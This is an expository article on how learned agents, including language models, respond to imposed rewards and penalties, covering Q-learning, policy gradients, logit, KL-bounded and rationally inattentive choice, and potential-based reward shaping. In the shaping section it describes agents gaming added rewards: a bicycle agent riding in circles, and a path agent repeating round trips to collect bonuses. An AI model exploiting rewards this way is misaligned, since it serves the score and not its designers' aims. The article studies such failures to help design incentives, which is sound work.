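# How learned AI agents respond to rewards and penalties set by others

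## What an imposed incentive is and how it reaches a learned agent

An imposed incentive is a reward, cost or penalty that someone attaches to an agent's options and that the agent cannot set. Road tolls and library fines are imposed incentives for people. For an artificial agent, a developer may deduct points in training for every unsafe command, an operator may put a price on each web search, and another agent may offer payment for a favour. A learned agent's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can tell from its code how it will respond to an incentive.

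Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial, error and reward. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's traditional view that the reward belongs to the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) notes, however, that the method relies on a user to define the reward so that it encourages some desired behaviour. With language models, a learned model of human preferences often replaces the environment's reward, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains gives the designer far more control over the result.

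### A robot with a step charge and a fine

Suppose a household robot has to cross a flat to its charging dock. The short route takes three moves and passes a vase, which the robot knocks over half the time. The long route takes five moves and passes nothing breakable. The owner charges 1 point per move, pays 10 points on arrival and deducts a fine, *F*, for a broken vase. Once the robot has started down a route it cannot turn back. (A step charge is a common device: the practice task in *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) has a reward of −1 for each ordinary step and +5 at the goal.)

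The robot is the agent. Its state is its situation at a given moment, here its position. An action is a move it can make from there. The policy is the rule, learned or given, that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A reward is the number that follows an action, and in this usage a fine is simply a negative reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Many set-ups also include a discount, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that the agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of

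$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t .$$

Without discounting (γ = 1), the short route has an expected return of 7 − *F*/2 and the long route a return of 5. They are equal at a fine of 4, which is the switching point, the penalty at which the agent moves from mostly choosing one option to mostly choosing another. With γ = 0.9, the dock's 10 points lose more value on the longer route, and the switching point rises to about 6.5. The same fine of 5 would therefore send a robot that doesn't discount the long way, while a robot with γ = 0.9 would still walk past the vase.

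The effect of a reward also depends on the agent's state. In a recycling-robot exercise on course slides from UMBC, the state is the battery's charge, either high or low. Searching brings a high reward but can drain the battery, waiting brings a small reward and drains nothing, and recharging brings no reward. The same reward for searching can therefore be worth pursuing when the charge is high but risky to pursue when it is low.

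### How a fine changes value estimates

The robot does not start out knowing any of these returns. Q-learning, one of the standard ways to learn them, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action: an estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses the best-looking actions after that. When a move leads from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, the algorithm corrects the estimate by the rule that Murphy gives:

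$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent just found and what it expected, and η is the fraction of that difference it corrects in each update.

Murphy applies the rule to a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, a discount of 0.9 and η = 1. With each episode, the reward affects the estimate for one earlier move. The first episode raises the estimate for the last move to 1, the second raises the estimate for the move before it to 0.9, and the third raises the estimate for the move before that to 0.81.

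A fine affects earlier estimates in the same way. Take the household robot with no discount, η = 0.2 and estimates that were correct before the fine: 7 for setting off on the short route, 8 for the move past the vase and 5 for the long route. The owner introduces a fine of 10 for breaking the vase, and the vase breaks. The estimate for the move past the vase falls from 8 to 6, but the estimate for setting off on the short route, which the robot uses to choose between routes, is still 7. On the next run that estimate falls to 6.6, still well above 5. Even if the vase broke every time, a robot that always picked the higher estimate would take the short route five times under the fine before switching to the long one.

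After that, the robot has the opposite problem. If it always takes the long route, it learns nothing more about the short one, so it would keep taking the long route even if the owner abolished the fine. More generally, Murphy states that Q-learning reliably finds the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Designers therefore make such agents pick a random action a small share of the time.

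### How a fine changes probabilities: the policy gradient

Q-learning is awkward to apply to a language model, because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, the network already is a policy and not a table of values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Course notes from McGill University (2023) give the simplest case. The agent holds a preference H(a) for each action and chooses action *a* with probability

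$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_b e^{H(b)}} .$$

Only the differences between preferences matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them changes nothing. The learning rule is to move the preferences in whatever direction raises expected reward (University of Edinburgh slides).

Finding that direction takes a small piece of calculus, which Lambert sets out. Expected return is the sum, over every possible run τ, of the run's probability times its return R(τ). The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient becomes

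$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, its weights. The logarithm of a run's probability splits into terms for the agent's choices and terms for the world's behaviour. The world's terms do not depend on θ and drop out. So the trainer needs no model of how vases fall or how a grader (the process that scores the agent's output) arrives at its score. It also follows that the fine enters the calculation only as part of R. The reason for the fine appears nowhere.

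In practice the trainer samples an action, observes its return, subtracts a baseline *b*, usually an average of returns, and applies the update called REINFORCE:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The robot starts with both preferences at 0, so it takes each route half the time. We set α = 0.1 and the baseline to 6, the average of 7 and 5. The robot samples the short route, breaks the vase and is fined 10, so its return is 7 − 10 = −3, which is 9 below the baseline. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to each route's preference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the route taken and −0.5 for the other. The short route's preference therefore moves to 0.1 × (−9) × 0.5 = −0.45 and the long route's to +0.45, which lowers the probability of the short route from 0.50 to 0.29. Without the fine, the same walk with the same broken vase would have returned 7, one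 point above the baseline, and the probability would have risen to 0.52.

The sign of the reward doesn't matter here. If the baseline is an average return of 6, a return of +5 makes an action less likely, just as a fine does. A small bonus and a small penalty have the same effect on this kind of learner if each is the same distance below its baseline. It is not at all obvious that this also holds for an agent that is told about its incentives in words.

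Averaged over the robot's choices, the expected change in its preference for the short route is α · π(short) · π(long) · (difference in expected return). The product of the two probabilities is 0.25 when the robot is undecided and 0.0099 when it takes the short route 99 times in 100. A fine therefore shifts an undecided agent's preference about twenty-five times as much as that of an agent with a settled habit. It also has very little effect on the preference for an action the agent almost never takes.

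*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the next token (a word or piece of a word) as a language model's action, the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the model's predicted distribution over tokens as the policy. Lambert adds that trainers commonly treat the whole response as a single action with a single score and no discount. Several popular algorithms then apply the same correction to every token in the response. A penalty for one bad sentence therefore makes the harmless sentences around it less likely too, and it takes many samples to separate the bad sentence from the harmless ones.

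The effect of a fine also depends on how the baseline is calculated. In one variant, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the trainer samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. Suppose four answers would each score 1, but one breaks a rule and is fined 0.5. That answer scores 0.5 below its baseline, the other three score about 0.17 above theirs, and the update favours compliance. If all four break the rule, they all score 0.5, so every difference is zero and the fine has no effect.

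### Two routes to the agent

The imposed incentives discussed so far are training incentives, which act by changing an agent's weights or value estimates. A stated incentive is instead a description of a reward or cost in the input to a model whose weights stay fixed, such as a line in the prompt that reads "each search costs 10 points". In the notation π_θ(a | s), a training incentive changes θ and a stated incentive changes *s*.

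Bignold and colleagues give an example that fits this contrast, though they use it to draw a slightly different one. Someone who eats some berries and falls ill learns from the consequence, while someone warned about the berries by a friend has only the friend's words. They observe that advice like the friend's requires a learner that already knows what the words mean and how to use them.

That presupposition explains why the same fine can work by one route and do nothing by the other. The Q-learning robot will walk on as before if it is given a note about the price of vases, because its table has no entry for notes. A language model can respond to the note on its first decision, but only if earlier training left it with a tendency to act on such sentences. In Lambert's illustration, a model that hasn't yet had instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and replies) may follow a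 question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Given a list of charges, such a model might well continue the list instead of acting on it.

A training penalty can also fail where a stated one works. If a model deletes a user's files once in 100,000 attempts, a training penalty on deletion will almost never be applied, but a stated penalty can have an effect before the model has deleted anything. Once training has stopped, points that an operator deducts in a ledger do nothing by themselves, since no update follows and no text reaches the model. The effect of a training penalty stays in the weights after the owner drops the penalty, whereas a stated penalty stops having an effect when the sentence is removed from the prompt.

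Developers can both state a fine in the prompt and subtract it from the reward during training. The updates then strengthen whatever in the network links the statement to the agent's behaviour, and the statement alone may later influence that behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way pursues reward itself or has only acquired the habits that were rewarded.

Reward shaping adds an extra reward or penalty, F, to a task's own reward, R, to guide learning. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes it as training the agent on R + F but judging it on R alone, where F can be any added term, not only a fine. He distinguishes this from methods that replace R or act on the policy directly. A bonus for facing the dock would be shaping, because the owner does not care which way the robot faces, but the fine for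 the vase is not shaping if the owner cares about the vase.

### What a response model is

Anyone who sets an incentive wants to know in advance what it will do. A response model is a function that takes the payoffs of an agent's options, with the incentive counted in, and gives the probability that the agent chooses each one. The simplest is best response: always choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Murphy compares two others, which in his field serve to make an agent explore but which work equally well as predictions. The ε-greedy rule takes the best-looking option except for a fixed share ε of random picks. The Boltzmann rule makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by a "temperature" τ, and economists know it as logit response. With two options, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, Murphy's figures for the probability of choosing A are these:

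| Payoff of A | Payoff of B | ε-greedy | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4.90 | 5.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5.05 | 4.95 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 7.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The two columns have very different implications for how the robot's owner should set the fine. If the robot is ε-greedy, a fine below 4 has no effect, and any fine above 4 has the full effect. If it follows the Boltzmann rule, the chance of taking the short route falls from 0.88 with no fine to 0.50 at a fine of 4 and 0.12 at a fine of 8, so even a small fine brings a small improvement and there is no threshold.

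A response model also needs the right payoffs as input. In the Q-learning example, the robot kept breaking vases for several runs because its estimates lagged behind the payoffs the owner had set. A model given the owner's payoffs would have predicted the robot's eventual behaviour but not its behaviour during those runs. The problem is worse with a stated incentive, because "10 points" in a prompt has no fixed value to the network that processes it, and an observer has to infer its weight from the network's choices.

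### Kinds of evidence

A theorem can establish, for any learner that meets its assumptions, which changes in reward alter the best behaviour. Whether a given neural network meets those assumptions is an empirical question. Training experiments address it directly. The experimenter varies a penalty, trains a new agent at each level and compares the results. This isolates the effect of a training incentive, but each penalty level requires a separate training run, so experiments tend to test only a few levels.

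Prompt experiments take fewer resources. A researcher can present thousands of stated prices to one fixed model and trace the whole response curve, including the point where its choices switch. But these experiments measure a reaction to text, and changing the wording may affect the choices as much as changing the price. Neither design shows whether a model acts *because* it expects a reward. To test that, experimenters change what a model believes its grader rewards, keep everything else fixed, and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

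Observations of frontier systems, the most capable of their time, come from outside any such design. They can show that a behaviour occurs under real incentives and at full scale, which no toy task can do. But if nobody varied the incentive, there is no comparison case, and several response models will usually fit the same incident.

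## Formal models of choice when a cost is imposed

Suppose an agent chooses between option A, which gives 10 points, and option B, which gives 8, and someone adds a penalty of *f* points to A. Option A then gives 10 − *f* points, which is 2 − *f* more than B. Models of the agent's response differ on how sharply the probability of choosing A changes with that difference, whether habit affects the choice, and whether the agent detects the penalty at all.

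### Best response and the expected fine

A best-responding agent always takes the option with the highest expected payoff, so it chooses A whenever *f* is below 2 and B whenever *f* is above 2. When *f* is exactly 2, the agent is indifferent, and the model does not predict which option it will choose.

This rule assumes that the agent knows the payoffs and can compare them without error or effort. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) object that real decision-makers lack the resources to do this. For example, a predator would catch an antelope before it could work out the best possible escape route.

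Many penalties apply only some of the time. If the agent pays a fine *F* with probability *q* whenever it takes A, the expected payoff of A is 10 − *qF*, and the agent switches to B only when *qF* exceeds the 2 points it gains by choosing A over B. With a 10% chance of detection the fine has to exceed 20, and with a 1% chance it has to exceed 200. A guaranteed charge of 3, a 10% chance of losing 30 and a 1% chance of losing 300 all have the same effect, because each lowers the expected payoff of A by 3.

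That equivalence needs two more assumptions. The agent must be indifferent to risk, since a risk-averse agent would be deterred more by the rare large fine than by the certain small one. It must also know *q*. An agent that takes A fifty times at a 1% risk has about a 60% chance of never paying the fine, so an agent that learns only from experience may have no reason to switch. A mean-based learner (one that rarely plays actions whose cumulative past payoff is clearly lower than another's) responds to the fines it has received, and their average per play may be far from *qF*.

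### Logit response

Logit response is the Boltzmann rule, usually written with a sensitivity β in place of the temperature τ, where β = 1/τ. In the example,

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta(10-f)}}{e^{\beta(10-f)} + e^{8\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2-f)}} .$$

With β = 1, the agent takes A 88% of the time with no penalty, 50% of the time at *f* = 2 and 12% of the time at *f* = 4. The formula is easier to work with as log-odds:

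$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta(2-f) .$$

The log-odds of choosing A fall linearly with the penalty *f*, so each extra point of penalty multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, about 0.37 when β = 1. In percentage points, though, the effect depends on how often the agent already chooses A. The first point of penalty lowers the share of A from 88% to 73%, while the seventh lowers it by only about one percentage point.

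*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, describes two standard ways to derive the logit formula. In one, the agent misjudges each payoff by a random error and then takes whichever option looks best. This produces logit choice exactly when the errors are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve. The paper notes that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why they should. The other derivation, by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, starts from the axiom that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available.

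The economist Gerard Debreu criticised that axiom in 1960 with an example now known as the red bus and the blue bus. The same problem arises with penalties. At *f* = 2, the logit agent takes A half the time. Adding an exact copy of A with the same penalty gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the probability of the penalised act rises from 50% to 67% only because the list is longer. A language model can word the same act in thousands of ways, so anyone who applies logit response to such a model has to decide what counts as a single option, and the prediction depends on that decision.

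Sometimes the size of a penalty depends on what another agent does. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended noisy choice to such cases. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to payoffs that depend on the other players' noisy responses. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that, as the noise goes to zero, the logit version approaches Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

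Nash and logit equilibria predict different responses to a larger fine. Suppose the agent is fined 4 points for taking A only if an inspector checks, and the inspector loses 1 point by checking but gains 2 by catching the agent. In the Nash equilibrium, the agent takes A half the time and the inspector checks half the time. If the fine doubles to 8, the agent still takes A half the time, because only that rate leaves the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking. The inspection rate falls from 50% to 25%. In the logit equilibrium with β = 1 for both players, doubling the fine lowers the agent's share of A from 50% to about 26% and the inspection rate from 50% to about 38%.

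Another weakness of the Nash equilibrium is that a tiny error in estimated payoffs can abruptly change the selected strategy, as Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They prove that a risk-averse version of quantal response equilibrium changes by at most a fixed multiple of the error.

### KL-bounded choice

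A logit agent with β = 0 picks at random, with equal chances for every option. Few trained agents would do that when nothing is at stake, because training has left them with habits. KL-bounded choice builds the habit in as a default policy, *p*₀, and charges the agent for departing from it. The agent chooses the probabilities *p* that maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} ,$$

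where *U*(*x*) is the payoff of option *x*. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the agent keeps to its default, and it grows as the agent puts more weight on options the default rarely picks. The solution is

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}} .$$

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes deliberation as transforming a prior distribution into a posterior one at a processing cost. Ortega and Braun go further and derive the form of the cost. They assume that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable events. The only function that fits is −(1/β) ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the event. The agent becomes a best responder as β goes to infinity and follows its default as β goes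 to zero.

Now give the agent a default of 90% on A, with β = 1. The odds of A are 9*e*^(2−*f*). The agent takes A 98.5% of the time with no penalty, 90% of the time at *f* = 2, and still 55% of the time at *f* = 4, when A is worth two points less than B. It switches only at *f* = 2 + ln 9, or about 4.2. In general, the switching point is

$$f^* = \text{gain from A} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)} .$$

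The habit works like a bonus of 2.2 points for A. If the fine is imposed with a probability of 10%, it has to exceed about 42 to make the agent switch, compared with 20 without the habit. A stronger habit increases the bonus only logarithmically, so a default of 99.9% moves the switching point to 8.9. Higher sensitivity reduces the bonus, so with β = 10 and the 90% default the agent switches at 2.2. The model also implies that no finite incentive can make the agent choose an act whose default probability is exactly zero.

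### Why training with a KL charge has this optimum

KL-bounded choice has a special claim on language models because developers often train them on nearly the same objective. They reward the model's responses but subtract a charge for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a given prompt, write π(*y*) for the probability of response *y*, *r*(*y*) for its reward and *c* for the KL coefficient, the size of the charge. Training tries to maximise

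$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

To find the optimum, define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/c} .$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = *c* ln[π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] + *c* ln *Z*. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = c\ln Z - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .$$

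The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. π\* is the KL-bounded formula with the reference model as the default and β = 1/*c*. A penalty of *f* on some kind of response multiplies its odds by *e*^(−*f*/*c*) at the optimum, so halving the KL coefficient changes this factor as much as doubling the penalty.

This result describes where the objective is highest, and training may stop well short of that point. It assumes that the network can represent π\* on every prompt at once, even though all prompts share the same weights, and that the reward, the reference model and the coefficient stay fixed. If a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference and trains again, the reward counts twice, and the odds of a penalised response are multiplied by *e*^(−2*f*/*c*).

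Training also has to sample an alternative to make the model favor it. Suppose the reference model picks B once in a million tries, the penalty on A is 20 and *c* = 1. The formula predicts that the trained model will almost always pick B. But 10,000 sampled responses have a 99% chance of containing no B. If they are all A, with the same return, the policy gradient gets no signal from the penalty. The KL term has no effect either, because the model is still at its reference. The trained model therefore still picks A almost every time.

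Proofs of convergence therefore need extra assumptions. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated traffic, uses a uniform default, so its target is plain logit response. Its guarantee requires, among other things, that policies adapt much faster than value estimates, that the agents' starting positions stop mattering over time, that sampling noise averages out, and that the game is well behaved near its equilibrium. Even then, the error bound shrinks slightly more slowly than the inverse cube root of the number of updates, so cutting it to a tenth takes more than a thousand times as many updates.

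The kind of randomness in an agent's choices also affects where its learning settles. Pham and colleagues write their learning dynamics in two forms that settle at different points, though they treat the two as equivalent. The first penalizes the agent for low entropy (for concentrating its choices) and settles at logit response. The second keeps moving a little probability back towards uniform choice and settles where each action's probability is inversely proportional to a constant minus the action's payoff. Noise alone is therefore not a reason to expect a logit curve from an agent that explores by picking actions at random.

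### Rational inattention

A penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent notices it. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models an agent whose actions can depend on what it observes only through a channel of limited capacity. Matějka and McKay apply the idea to a choice between discrete options. Their agent starts with prior beliefs about the payoffs, chooses what to find out, and then takes the option that looks best, with λ deducted from its payoff for each unit of information. Information is measured by the expected fall in entropy, which is proportional to the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions the agent would have to ask.

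When the options' true payoffs are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the agent chooses option *i* with probability

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}} .$$

This looks like KL-bounded choice with β = 1/λ, but the weights *P*⁰ are not a habit that someone can read off in advance. Each is the overall frequency with which the agent ends up choosing that option, and it follows from the agent's beliefs and from λ. For every option the agent uses, the weights must satisfy

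$$\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[\frac{e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}\right] = 1 ,$$

where the average runs over the agent's prior beliefs. If the options look alike in advance, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to logit response.

If the penalty on A is fixed and the agent already knows it, there is nothing to find out. The agent is then a plain best responder and switches at 2. To see the effect of attention, suppose instead that the penalty applies on a fraction *g* of occasions and that the agent must pay to learn whether this is one of them. With λ = 1 and a penalty above 2, solving the condition for two options gives

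$$P^0_A = \frac{1-g}{1-e^{\,2-f}} - \frac{g}{e^{2}-1} ,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Take a penalty of 4. If it applies half the time, *P*⁰ is one half, and the agent takes A on 88% of the free occasions and 12% of the penalised ones, just like the logit agent. If it applies 20% of the time, the agent takes A on 98% of the free occasions and 53% of the penalised ones. Below about 12%, the agent stops checking and takes A every time, *including* when the penalty applies. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe the same effect in an employer who accepts or rejects an applicant unseen once prior expectations are strong enough.

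The table shows the share of choices that go to A. In the last column, the penalty applies on 10% of occasions, and the figures cover only those.

| Penalty on A | Best response | Logit, β = 1 | KL-bounded, default 90% on A, β = 1 | Rational inattention, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 88% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 2 | either | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 12% | 55% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 31% | 40% |
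| 6 | 0% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |

The inattentive agent ignores the penalty up to about 4.2 and then reacts fast, because the possible loss is now large enough to be worth checking for.

If a fine falls at random on 10% of occasions, a best responder that cannot predict it stops choosing A once the fine exceeds 20. An agent that can check in advance, at a cost, starts doing so when the fine reaches 4.2, and then avoids A almost only when a fine is coming. At a fine of 10, it takes A on 98% of the free occasions and 0.3% of the fined ones, or 88% overall. Raising the fine to 1,000 leaves that overall share almost unchanged. The expected-fine condition therefore holds only where the agent cannot detect enforcement in advance.

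Maćkowiak and colleagues think the theory best describes repeated decisions with plenty of available information, and fits quick one-off decisions less well. They also report evidence against measuring the cost by entropy. In experiments, people found it much harder to tell 49 balls on a screen from 51 than to tell 10 from 90, yet the entropy cost of distinguishing two equally likely possibilities is the same in both cases. λ has a natural meaning when an AI agent must use a tool call or a long stretch of reasoning to discover a charge. Its meaning is much less natural when a short prompt already states the charge, since the network processes that text whether the charge matters or not.

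### The identification problem

In the logit formula, β appears only multiplied by the difference in payoffs, so a single observed frequency can't separate the two. Suppose an agent takes A 62% of the time when there is no penalty, which gives log-odds of about 0.5. The agent could have a sensitivity (β) of 0.25 and value A's extra 2 points in full, or it could have a sensitivity of 1 and treat those 2 points as worth only half a point.

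Varying the penalty *f* helps in part. If the agent gives each penalty point a weight *w* and values A's advantage at *g*, the log-odds of choosing A are β(*g* − *wf*). The switching point is *f* = *g*/*w*, from which the observer can learn how the agent trades penalty points against A's advantage. The log-odds fall by β*w* per penalty point, but varying *f* cannot separate β from *w*. An observer who assumes that points count at face value (*w* = 1) can estimate β, but the estimate depends on that assumption.

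Fitted sensitivity also depends on the units of the payoffs. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) point out that multiplying every payoff by ten divides the fitted sensitivity by ten. They add that the fitted value absorbs the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens. They treat fitted sensitivities of language models as summaries that depend on the payoffs, not as measures of rationality.

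Habit can also be hard to distinguish from preference. A KL-bounded agent with a 90% default for A and a KL coefficient of β = 1 behaves exactly like a logit agent that values A 2.2 points more than the designer supposed. Changing the penalty can't tell them apart. Changing the sampling temperature can't either when the choice comes down to a single token, because it divides all the log-odds by the same number and leaves the switching point in place. Retraining with a different KL coefficient could distinguish them. If the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5, the habit is worth half as many points, so the KL-bounded agent's switching point falls from 4.2 to 3.1. An agent whose preference for A is worth a fixed 2.2 points would still switch at 4.2.

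Rational inattention is just as hard to identify from a single setting. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior (what the agent expects before seeing the options) and a suitable information cost, the choice probabilities under rational inattention can match those of any model that adds random errors to payoffs. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to change the prior as well as the payoffs.

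### Observations that would refute each model

Best response with known payoffs is the easiest model to refute. If an agent keeps choosing both options at *f* = 4, where one is clearly better, it is not best-responding to those payoffs. It could still be best-responding if it values the points differently, but then it would always choose A on one side of a single switching point and always choose B on the other. A gradual change in how often one fixed agent chooses A as *f* varies rules this out.

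Models of noisy choice in general are much harder to refute. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that quantal response equilibrium can match any mixture of behaviour in any single game if the modeller is free to choose the errors. For example, an agent might take A 70% of the time at *f* = 4, even though A is 2 points worse than B. The model fits this behaviour if A's payoff has an error of +3 with probability 0.7 and −7 with probability 0.3, because the error averages zero and makes A look better than B exactly 70% of the time. A good fit at one penalty level is therefore no evidence for the model. The paper adds that researchers typically estimate a new sensitivity for each version of a game, and that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested whether one error distribution held across versions and rejected that hypothesis.

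The model becomes testable once the errors are assumed to stay the same as payoffs change. Raising the penalty on A, with everything else fixed, then cannot make the agent choose A more often. If the errors also treat all options alike, the agent must choose the option with the higher payoff more often. The KL-bounded agent violates this at *f* = 4, where it takes the worse option 55% of the time. Logit response with face-value payoffs is stricter still, because the log-odds of choosing A must fall linearly with *f* and reach zero at *f* = 2. Under this model, an agent that takes A 88% of the time with no penalty and 50% of the time at *f* = 2 must take it 12% of the time at *f* = 4, so a stable 30% there would refute the model.

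For KL-bounded choice, the experimenter should measure the default separately by recording how often the agent picks each option when neither carries a reward or penalty. The log-odds under a penalty must then equal the default log-odds plus β(2 − *f*). If two copies of a model start with defaults of 90% and 50% on A and are trained identically with the same coefficient, their log-odds should still differ by ln 9 after training. If the gap closes, either the model of choice is wrong or the training did not reach its optimum, and the experimenter can't tell which from the choices alone.

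An agent that kept choosing both options when it knew the penalty was fixed would contradict rational inattention, because it would have nothing left to find out. The model also predicts that changing how often a penalty of 4 applies will shift the agent's choices on penalised and free occasions together, with the gap in log-odds staying at 4/λ as long as the agent uses both options. Matějka and McKay prove that under rational inattention, adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which no model of random errors with fixed payoffs can produce. For example, with a 10% chance of a penalty of 4, the agent never takes B. If we add an option C that yields 30 when the penalty is off and loses 30 when it is on, the agent has a strong reason to check whether the penalty is on. Whenever it finds the penalty on, it takes B, so B's share rises from zero to about one choice in ten.

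## Theorems on which reward changes alter the best behaviour

A designer who adds rewards to speed up learning may change what the agent learns to do, because a bonus at one step in a series of moves can lead the agent to give up reward at another. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of each circle headed towards the goal and earned the reward.

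Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short path. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and later rewards are not discounted. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. The agent can repeat these trips without limit, and a hundred of them earn as much as reaching the goal.

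Deducting 3 points for each move away from the goal fixes this. The agent then loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′* the term

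$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

A policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds for any function of the state used as the potential, even a badly chosen one.

To prove this, add up the extra rewards along a run that visits the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0) .$$

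The potential of each state in the middle of the run appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. In a task that never ends, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so the extra reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

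The same sum, started from a later state *s*, shows what happens to action values:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) .$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays best. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to the values of any policy, not only the optimal one. A policy that falls half a point short of the best return therefore still falls half a point short after shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975, more than two decades before Ng and colleagues.

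The household robot chooses between a short route of three moves past a vase and a long route of five moves. To encourage progress, its owner sets the potential Φ to minus the number of moves still needed to reach the dock, so Φ is −3 at the start and 0 at the dock. Without discounting, the short route earns three bonuses of 1 point. The first move of the long route leaves the robot four moves from the dock and loses it 1 point, and the next four moves earn 1 point each. Both routes gain 3 points, so the vase fine at which the robot switches routes stays at 4.

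If the owner had given the bonuses without the deduction, the short route would have gained 3 points and the long route 4. The switching point would have fallen from 4 to 2, even though this robot can't turn back and so can't go in circles.

The formula must use the agent's own discount factor. If the owner gives undiscounted differences in potential to a robot with γ = 0.9, the bonuses are worth about 2.7 points on the short route and 2.1 on the long one, which favours the short route. A designer who doesn't know how an agent discounts later rewards can't be sure that a bonus is neutral.

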